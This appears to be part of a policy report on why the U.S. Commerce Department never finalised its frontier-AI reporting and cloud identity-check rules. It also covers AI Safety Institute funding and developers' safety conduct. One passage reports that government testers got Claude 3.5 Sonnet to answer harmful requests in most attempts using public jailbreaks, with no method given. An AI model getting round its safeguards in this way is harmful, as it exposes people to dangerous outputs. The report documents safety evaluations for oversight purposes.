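In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that the reporting requirement would cover at most 15 companies, which it described as "well-resourced technology companies." It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time.

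### What people said about it

The main industry groups did not object to reporting itself. SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) all said that BIS had underestimated the work and should ask for reports less often. The Chamber wanted them once a year, while the other two would also have accepted every six months. The Chamber said a single report would need input from a company's lawyers and from the people who run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customer demand.

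None of the three gave a better estimate, and the cost was small for companies of this size. BIS's cloud proposal put a lawyer's time at $157 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, 333 hours cost about $52,000. Even at ten times BIS's estimate, a company would have spent about $520,000 a year, while a single reportable training run cost tens of millions. Annual reporting would also have deprived the government of much of its early warning. Unless BIS extended the six-month look-ahead as well, a company could have planned, trained and released a model between two reports.

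The industry groups had a better point about security. BIS wanted companies to email their notifications. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password is dangerous if a hacker can read the inbox. These reports would have described the defences around some of the world's most valuable models. The groups also wanted the reports exempted from freedom-of-information requests. CCIA asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30, and complained that the definition of a "training run" was unclear. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds.

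Safety groups supported the proposal, and several wanted more. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), from a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, called it valuable and "thoughtfully limited in scope". Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, called it "a promising first step" but asked for a great deal on top:

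- notice within one week when a model shows an unexpected dangerous ability
- the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that companies might discard
- profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and any financial ties to the developer
- a confidential channel through which employees could contact BIS
- a register of large collections of advanced chips

The one-week limit would have fixed the worst fault in BIS's timetable, which could let a developer wait almost three months to report a dangerous result. The request for raw data was also sensible. Chaudhry noted that companies usually report average results, but the worst result may matter most for biological attacks because one success could be catastrophic.

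The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also called for a way for employees and outsiders to report. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reporting duties and urged Congress to authorise them explicitly. Green-Lowe, who ran that group, had criticised the order for its weak enforcement but still thought the reports were worth having.

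### What the cloud rule would have required

The cloud rule's identity checks predate Executive Order 14110. They began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office. BIS asked for comments that September and received 21, but it didn't publish a proposal until January 2024, after Biden's order had added the provisions on AI.

That proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required American cloud companies to collect names, contact details and payment details from every customer, foreign or domestic. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and of foreigners who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certified each year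 that their checks were up to date. Companies could have designed their own checks, and the bureau decided not to require national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

A foreign reseller would have needed a similar system. If evidence showed that a reseller was not running one, the American company would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The rule would also have required cloud companies to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. They would have had 30 days if the transaction went through a reseller. Each report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected dates, the type of chip, how the weights would be protected, and any serious breach in the previous four years, such as a theft of weights. American developers had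 no equally clear duty to report thefts of their own models. BIS's examples of reportable transactions included an American company investing in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits.

BIS planned to set the technical conditions, including the minimum size of a covered training run, in separate notices that it could update as the technology changed. Until it issued them, cloud companies would presumably have used the order's interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

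Unlike the reporting rule, the proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary cut off some customers. Using "special measures" from the 2021 order, the Secretary could have barred cloud companies from serving a foreigner who repeatedly used American servers for cyberattacks, or restricted accounts from a country where many people did so. This partly answers Green-Lowe's complaint that the government could not block foreign customers. But the Secretary could not have used this power against a customer just for training a powerful model. Cloud companies also would not have had to act until 180 days after the Secretary's decision, though BIS observed that attackers quickly move to new servers.

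BIS was very unsure what the rule would cost. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The high estimate includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS thought most did not resell cloud services. BIS expected a report on a training run to take about 20 minutes.

Some commenters in 2021 thought attackers could evade identity checks. Others feared that the special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign providers. BIS accepted the argument that the rule should not treat an American company's foreign subsidiaries as American providers. A foreign customer might then have been able to avoid the checks by renting from a subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

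Alan Estevez, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that the proposal "puts foreign malicious cyber actors on notice that we are taking action", but the proposal did no more than give them notice.

### Why BIS finished neither rule

There is little direct evidence about the cause of the delay, so any explanation has to rest mostly on the dates.

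The novelty of the reporting rule probably explains much of the wait for a proposal. BIS needed to see how developers answered the survey, and inconsistent answers might have shown it the points it later clarified, such as sparsity and how to count operations. Novelty is a poor explanation for the wait on the cloud rule, because banks have checked their customers' identities for decades and BIS had been considering identity checks for cloud customers since 2021.

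Required procedure explains only part of the delay. The comment period on the reporting rule lasted 30 days, the minimum that the DPA normally allows, and followed the 229-day wait. The act also permits temporary regulations without prior comment in urgent circumstances, but BIS would have struggled to claim urgency because it believed that almost no model in use crossed the threshold.

Legal caution may also have slowed BIS, though the evidence for this is weak. BIS argues at length in its proposal that the defence industry needs these reports, as one would expect from an agency worried about a lawsuit, and the Center for AI Policy's appeal to Congress suggests that supporters also wanted firmer legal ground. But none of the three industry groups disputed BIS's authority in their comments.

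Competing work best explains why BIS didn't finish the reporting and cloud rules in the administration's final months. BIS was also writing export controls on advanced chips, and Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* described the office responsible for the cloud rule as "nascent". Yet that same office proposed a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars on 26 September 2024 and published the final version 112 days later, on 16 January 2025. BIS also published a broad rule on exports of AI chips and model weights on 15 January. It was able to finish rules quickly, but it gave these two priority. After Trump won the November election on a platform that promised to repeal the order, BIS had even less reason to spend its last weeks on rules that depended on it.

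### What finishing the rules would have changed

After the revocation, both rules seem to have remained proposals, which are not binding. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed, using text collected in March 2025. In February 2026, an online tracker still listed the reporting rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) as a proposal. Such databases could miss a withdrawal, but a final rule would have had to appear in the Federal Register, and there is no sign of one.

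The cloud rule still has more legal support than the reporting rule. Its identity checks for direct customers rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which his revocation of Biden's order did not affect, so BIS could in principle still finish that part. The duties concerning resellers and training runs came from Biden's order, as did the instruction to collect developers' reports, though the DPA power behind that instruction survives. On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review agency actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new AI policy.

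A final reporting rule would have been harder to remove than the order. Trump revoked the order with a signature, whereas BIS would normally have had to publish a repeal, take comments and give reasons. But this protection would have been modest. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can strike down rules that agencies finished late in the previous one, with only simple majorities and the president's signature. BIS could also have made the rule almost useless immediately by no longer sending developers questions.

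Finishing the rule earlier would have mattered more. After comments closed on 11 October 2024, the first notification date that BIS could realistically have met was 15 January 2025. Developers would then have had until at least 14 February to answer its questions, 25 days after the order was revoked. If the rule had been in force by 15 July 2024, BIS could have collected two full rounds of answers, the first in August, when OpenAI was probably still training GPT-4.5.

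The cloud rule's identity checks were even less likely to take effect in time. BIS expected to give companies up to a year to comply, so even if it had published a final rule the day comments closed, companies might not have had to start checking customers until April 2025.

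## Money and staff at the AI Safety Institute and the Commerce Department

Even under a finished reporting rule, the Commerce Department would only have received documents. Reports restrain a developer only if officials have the staff and money to read, check and respond to them. The order could assign this work, but only Congress could appropriate money for it.

In February 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, a researcher who works on testing AI systems, called the new AI Safety Institute an "unfunded mandate" in VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. The Biden administration had announced the institute shortly after the order, as part of NIST, and it was the government's specialist team for testing frontier models. But developers' reports went to BIS, another part of the Commerce Department, so the resources of both bodies matter.

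### BIS, where the reports went

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeks 17% Budget Hike in FY 2025* (2024). This matched the previous year's amount, so inflation slightly reduced the budget's real value just as the order gave BIS new work. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. That left about 533 people, most of them working on export controls. The division responsible for the AI survey had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, and BIS had not planned its long-term staffing since 2016.

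In March 2024, BIS asked for $8.9 million and ten new positions to carry out the order in fiscal 2025. It warned in its *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) that without them it "will be unable to implement" section 4.2. Three of the ten would have been trade and industry analysts working on developers' reports. The other seven, for the cloud rules, were four compliance specialists, two intelligence researchers and a policy writer. None of the ten was a computer scientist or a biologist. BIS apparently planned to contract out most of its technical work, since $4.8 million of the $5.6 million for the reporting work was for outside services.

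The warning was exaggerated, at least in the short run. BIS had already sent its survey and proposed the cloud rule without the extra money, and it proposed the reporting rule that September, also without it. BIS said in the request that it could do the cloud-rule work by cutting something else. But the request, made about six weeks after BIS sent developers the survey, also listed things BIS still had to obtain, including technical expertise, a team to check survey answers, and a secure way to collect companies' confidential data regularly.

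In the same request, BIS offered to cut $13.0 million from related work, more than the new money for the order. Of that, $9.0 million would come from a planned secure facility and support contracts for the office that handled the cloud rule, and $3.9 million from its industrial studies under the DPA.

BIS also admitted that it would have "significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities" until it could modernise its computer systems. The systems it most wanted to replace dated from 2006 and 2008 and handled export licences and investigations, and the AI reports may have been kept elsewhere. Still, the admission makes trade groups' worries about emailing BIS descriptions of how companies protected their models more understandable.

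Fiscal 2025 began on 1 October 2024, and Congress was still funding the government through stopgap laws when Trump revoked the order. These laws normally hold agencies to the previous year's spending, so the order almost certainly ended before BIS received any of the $8.9 million.

### NIST and its institute

NIST was much larger than BIS, but it was losing money.

| Body | Level before the request | Requested for fiscal 2025 |
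|---|---|---|
| BIS | $191.0 million, 585 positions | $223.4 million, 611 positions |
| NIST | $1,460.0 million | $1,498.5 million |
| NIST's work on AI | $35.0 million, 28 positions | $82.7 million, 72 positions |
| AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million of NIST's existing funds | $50.0 million, shared with NIST's other work on the order |

Congress cut NIST's budget by over 10% in fiscal 2024, as advocates for more funding point out, including Public Knowledge in its *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2025) and Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). That figure overstates the squeeze because the totals include community projects, which is money that NIST passes on to others. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) lists those projects separately. Without them, NIST's funding fell from $1,232.5 million to $1,157.0 million, or about 6%. Its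 research programmes lost just under 4% and its buildings budget about a third.

Even that hurt NIST, whose director, Laurie Locascio, told Congress that it had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdocs, and cut back some programmes, as AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reported.

The institute drew on the same shrinking budget. In January 2024, four senators asked for $10 million to establish it, according to the law firm Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress instead let NIST spend up to $10 million of its existing research money on the institute, which left less for NIST's other research.

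In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, Locascio (2024) asked Congress for $50.0 million for the institute and NIST's other work on the order. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) proposed 44 new AI positions, including 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. NIST promised that its new testbeds would evaluate three benchmarks in 2025 and 12 in 2029 with the money, and none without it. The institute's allowance stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2025 and 2026.

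Those positions were spread across NIST's AI work, and there seems to be no official headcount for the institute itself from the period when the order was in force. The institute was new, and the administration named its director in February 2024, after BIS had sent out its survey, and the institute's head of AI safety in April, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

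NIST's buildings were also in poor condition. In March 2024, the Washington Post reported black mould, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet, floods and minimal staffing, according to a summary by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Post had interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former employees. Locascio was asking for money when she testified in May. She said roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and a laboratory in Boulder had to work around power failures. She also cited a National Academies estimate that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards.

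Most of this damage affected physical laboratories. Evaluators can test many AI models in an ordinary office if the power and internet work. The shortage of money for staff and computing probably hurt the institute more than the mould did.

### What it takes to check a report

If a developer reports that its red team got no serious help with biological weapons from a model, an analyst could read the report in a day, but checking whether the finding is right would be much harder.

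Officials would need access to the model, preferably to a version without safeguards, since a test of the public version may only show that it refuses to answer. They would need biologists to judge the answers and engineers who know how to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. They would also need computing power to run many attempts, and more to retrain the model and see what others could make it do. For some weapons, judging whether an answer is useful requires classified knowledge, so the evaluators would need clearances and secure rooms. If the developer handed over the model's weights, the government would have to protect them from foreign spies.

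The institute could not buy much computing power with $10 million. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each H100 chip, that would have rented about 570 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. At the same price, renting the chips that OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4.5 would cost $10 million every two to five days. Testing a finished model takes far less computation than training it, so the institute could still have run useful tests. It could not have repeated a developer's largest experiments.

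### The comparison with Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* found that the United States had announced less funding for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore had for theirs. The announcements covered different numbers of years, and the group conceded that the annual American figure was "middling at best".

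The American and British institutes are easier to compare using figures from 2026, by which time the American one was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that July, CAISI had about $15 million for the year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News that November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), counted only the $10 million and put it at about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

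The loan shows that an administration can find some money for testing without a new appropriation. Biden's officials might have tried something similar, though an extra $5 million a year would have left the institute far behind Britain's.

### No right to see a model

The American institute could test a model only if the developer agreed, and more money would not have changed that. The Biden administration had set it up inside NIST. Congress had let NIST spend money on it but had not defined its duties or given it any powers, so a later administration could redirect or close it. BIS could demand information under section 705, but it is doubtful that this included a working copy of a model, and the order did not tell BIS to ask for one.

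The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer considers it more influential. It works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Critics of the order who focus on legal powers may therefore underrate money and standing within government, which seem to have made a difference in Britain.

Members of Congress have tried to establish the American institute, now called CAISI, in law. A Senate committee approved a bill to do so in 2024, and its sponsors introduced a new version in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a similar bill by Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. It would authorise $20 million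 a year, the most that House appropriators would allow. Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, but he still thought CAISI would eventually need about that much, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and let it do somewhat more of its current work. This would help, but it would not give CAISI the power to demand models.

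### Whether a small team could have been enough

A defender of the order can reply that the government did not need a large staff. BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would have sent no more than 60 quarterly notifications a year, or 20 for each of the three analysts BIS wanted to hire. A few very good people can also do a lot. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington.

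Other departments had relevant experts too. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed $37 million that Biden requested for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Much of the government's cyber expertise is in the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

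I think this reply is right about reading the reports, but only partly right about checking them.

A small team can ask good questions, and a cooperative developer can lend it a model and the computers to run it. The team will struggle if the developer refuses, or if several companies finish models in the same month. Experts in other departments could have helped, but the order assigned nobody to bring them together when a worrying report arrived.

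Money would not have quickly solved the staffing problem either. The best-paid new AI posts in NIST's request paid about $164,000. In July 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources and that the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

### After the order

The institute continued after the order ended, but the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" to reflect a focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. A year later, an Ars Technica headline described America's security teams as "gutted" by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. It is unclear how many of the institute's own evaluators left in the 2025 cuts.

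BIS did better, at least in the president's budget. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that Trump asked Congress to give the bureau $303 million for fiscal 2026, 59% more than it received in 2024. The increase was mainly for export controls, and the order's reporting duties were gone by then.

CAISI's workload kept growing. By June 2026, it had testing agreements with five major developers and was also evaluating Chinese models. Trump's order that month invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. CAISI's entire $15 million, split evenly among the five developers, would have come to $3 million each.

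CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026, the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

By November, the AI Safety Institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would let politics influence the test results, while others thought it might bring the center more money. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had already asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

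## Whether the reporting duties changed what developers did

Even an understaffed office can influence a company that expects to answer its questions. A developer that must describe its bioweapons tests to the government may decide to run better ones, whether or not anybody at BIS has time to read the answer. If the reporting duties worked like this, developers should have behaved differently in ways that outsiders could at least partly observe:

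- testing models more thoroughly before release
- letting government experts test them too
- protecting model weights better
- publishing more about their models' dangers
- delaying or changing a release because of what a test found

The order required developers to report on their tests and the security of their model weights, so the reporting duties most likely affected those two areas, if they had any effect. It did not require developers to publish anything or give government testers access, so any changes in publication or government testing would have been side effects.

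A change in a developer's conduct is an effect of the reporting duties only if the developer would not have made it anyway. The best evidence would be conduct that improved after BIS sent out its survey in January 2024 and worsened after Trump revoked the order a year later. Even that pattern would not prove much, because developers had other reasons to change in both years.

### What the public knows about the reports

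BIS did receive reports. In the Federal Register, it referred to companies that had completed the survey, but it did not name them or say how many there were. Its estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds doesn't establish that number, because the survey went to companies that BIS thought were developing or planning large models, and some of those may never have crossed a threshold.

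For most of 2024, outsiders did not know what form the reporting took. According to Mondaq, they learned only from BIS's September proposal that companies had been answering a survey. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out that BIS's past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order called for reports on an ongoing basis. As far as outsiders can tell, the new survey also covered only a single point in time.

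At least one freedom-of-information request, *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), asked for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company had sent the Commerce Department under section 4.2. The requester was guessing which companies had reported, so the list isn't evidence that they did. NIST handled the request, although the reports had gone to BIS, and no company's report seems to have become public as a result.

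Other requests sought different records. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, asked in November 2023 for the department's legal reasoning and officials' emails. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) replied that it could not meet the statutory 20-day deadline, and in January Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced a lawsuit. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) sought BIS's documents on the Trump administration's voluntary review of frontier models. Protect Democracy (2026) told a court that BIS had not acknowledged the request by 1 September 2026, more than three weeks after the request.

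There is no public record of how the government responded to any company's answers. The best account of what officials hoped for comes from Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, who spoke on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast in June. He said the order "doesn't limit what they can develop" but made companies hand over much more detailed test results than they published. He also expected companies to change their procedures in response to the government's questions, which would be based on testing guidance that the AI Safety Institute would publish in July.

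That theory is sensible, but it was probably never tested. The institute published its draft guidance on 26 July 2024, six months after BIS sent its only known survey. The rule that would have let BIS ask again every quarter was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. No public evidence suggests that any developer was asked a question based on the guidance.

Buchanan also said the order would "make sure they're actually doing the safety tests", which was more than section 4.2 required. But when the host asked whether companies were telling the government everything, he said he was sure none of them were.

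### Before, during and after the duties

The companies had already promised to do much of what the order asked about. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023, 101 days before Biden signed the order, and eight more followed in September. They promised to red-team their models, with outside help, for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments, protect unreleased weights, and publish reports on what their models could do.

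Some of these practices were even older. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and, with help from more than 50 outside experts, spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It published the results in a system card, a developer's public account of a model's abilities, dangers and tests.

The order added a legal requirement to report. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) noted that voluntary commitments let companies share whatever they want, whenever they want, whereas BIS's proposed rule would have let the government choose the questions.

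The table gives some of the clearest public examples from each period. Its figures on 16 companies come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared companies' public records with their promises.

| Conduct | Before the order | While reports were compulsory | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months | Of 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show tests on every risk they had promised to cover | Tests continued, but xAI released Grok 4 without a system card |
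| Access for American government testers | No known agreement | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 |
| Security of weights | 15 companies promised it | 5 of 16 companies had published evidence of any promised measure | Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025 |
| Published safety information | GPT-4's system card came out on release day | GPT-4o's came out 87 days after release | Grok 4's came out 42 days after release |
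| Delayed or altered releases | GPT-4 waited for tests | OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice feature by about a month | Anthropic gave Mythos only a partial release in 2026 |

Developers do not obviously seem to have behaved better while reports were compulsory than before or after. OpenAI arguably handled GPT-4o worse than it had handled GPT-4. Buchanan said on the podcast in June 2024 that companies published lengthy test reports whenever they released a major system, and he named GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI had briefly described the model's test results in May, but it did not publish the system card until August.

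OpenAI's postponement of its voice feature is the closest thing to a safety delay in that period. The company said it needed more time partly to make the feature better at detecting and refusing certain content and partly to prepare for millions of users, and it did not mention the government.

Examples like these can't isolate the order's effect, because developers were under several other pressures. At a summit in Britain days after Biden signed the order, leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the Paris summit in February 2025 they would publish frameworks explaining when they would consider a model too dangerous to develop or release. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, before the order, while OpenAI published its own in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in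 May 2024.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gave companies another reason to document their tests. Its duties on general-purpose models did not apply until a year later, but companies that sold their models in Europe had to prepare for them. A developer that expanded its safety team in late 2024 may have done so to prepare for the Act, to follow its own framework, to report to BIS, or because its models were getting better at dangerous tasks.

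### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The best-documented contact between the government and frontier developers in 2024 was a pair of agreements, unrelated to the survey, that the AI Safety Institute announced with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to measure and reduce risks. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the institute, working with its British counterpart, planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

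The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. A company could therefore have withdrawn without penalty.

The American and British institutes tested two models before release under these arrangements. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings 28 days later. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later. Both reports came out too late for the public to use them to object before a release, though the companies may have heard the findings earlier.

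The institutes compared each model with earlier ones on tasks in biology, hacking and software development. On 40 publicly available hacking challenges, the American institute found that the new Claude solved 32.5%, slightly less than the best earlier model's 35%. The o1 model solved 45%, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved. These results showed steady progress but no obvious need for urgent action.

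The testers also tried to make Claude answer harmful requests. They succeeded in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic released the model anyway. Other companies' models had the same weakness and Anthropic had further safeguards outside the model, so the release was less reckless than it sounds. Still, government experts found a flaw, and it did not prevent the release.

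The reports did not say how many days or staff hours the tests took. They called the findings preliminary and said the institutes had limited time and resources. They did not say whether either model was safe enough to release, and there is no public evidence that either company delayed or changed its model because of the reports.

A defender of the order could still count the tests as a success for it. The institute grew out of the same White House effort as the order, and companies may have welcomed voluntary tests partly to show that they did not need stricter rules. Buchanan said in June 2024 that companies had already promised early access, so they had decided to cooperate before the August agreements.

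However, the tests are weak evidence that compulsory reporting changed what developers did. Officials had to ask for access because their office had no power to demand it. Google and Microsoft were also training very large models and had presumably received the survey, but they did not sign testing agreements with the institute until 2026. Being required to report therefore did not lead them to open their models to the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two best records of keeping their earlier promises, which suggests that the institute was testing the models of developers that already took testing seriously.

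### How researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of those promises. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. They looked for answers in what 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

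The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%.

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, one of the subjects the order asked about. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits their other results. If the other five companies scored at most two out of three, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

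The researchers counted only public evidence, so these scores don't show that the companies' security was poor. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret from attackers, and a developer could have described its security to BIS in detail and still scored zero. The average also includes companies such as Salesforce, for which protecting the weights of a frontier model was not a pressing problem.

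The study credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because of their testing agreements. Other developers had presumably answered BIS's compulsory survey by then, but the study gave them no credit because their answers weren't public.

The companies most likely to have received the survey scored highest. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. A defender of the order might cite this gap, but those six were also rich and prominent, and all had signed in the first round. The researchers thought the first signatories' business practices probably fit the commitments better. Because they scored each company only once, near the end of the order's time in force, the study cannot show whether the order led any company to improve.

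Two other scorecards cover more than one period, and they support opposite conclusions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, checks how many of 100 kinds of information developers make public. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023, just before the order, to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. At first glance, this pattern supports the order's defenders.

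The order probably did not cause the rise. The rise included developers whose models were far below the 10^26 threshold, and in 2024 the researchers began asking companies to send them information for the index, which prompted new disclosures. They also changed many of the questions and some of the companies before the 2025 edition. The order required developers to report to the government in confidence, so it gave them no particular reason to tell the public.

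In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on their broader safety practices. Anthropic rose from a C in December 2024 to a C+ a year later, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and OpenAI from a D+ to a C+. All three got better grades after the order was revoked. The institute also changed its questions, which may explain part of the improvement, but the grades don't suggest that the leading developers abandoned safety once they no longer had to report.

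### Conduct after the revocation

The cleanest period for comparison is the 194 days from 20 January to 2 August 2025. The order had been revoked, the European duties on general-purpose models did not yet apply, and California's law was still months away. Little besides ordinary law and their own promises held American developers to their safety practices. Those promises still included the White House commitments, which the revocation did not cancel.

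OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, weeks after the order was revoked. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 on the day of its release, and xAI published none for Grok 3. Both developers had been under the same federal reporting duty until the revocation freed them from it, so the difference must have come from the companies themselves.

Several other developers published safety documents late or not at all in those months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI missed its own May deadline for finishing its safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a system card.

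This looks like a decline, and some of these lapses were hard to reconcile with the companies' promises. But GPT-4o's system card, released while reports were compulsory, took about twice as long to appear as Grok 4's. Late publication also doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. Google may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro thoroughly and taken three weeks to write up the results, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it had.

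Anthropic became more cautious when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding protections against theft of the model's weights and against the model's use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It said it had not established that the model needed these protections but could no longer rule out that it did. Anthropic's own policy required them, and by then no federal reporting duty covered the model.

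Access for government testers grew most after the duties had ended. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) said the companies would share unreleased models so that CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, could test them for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Concern had grown since Anthropic's partial release of Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. No new law compelled the agreements. However, the administration was already considering a review system, and sources at the companies told Axios that they were cooperating with it.

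When Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews the next month, CSIS doubted that it would change much in practice, because most major developers already had testing agreements. The public learned little about how those agreements worked. The Commerce Department's page on the May tests disappeared within about a week, according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, and officials did not immediately explain why.

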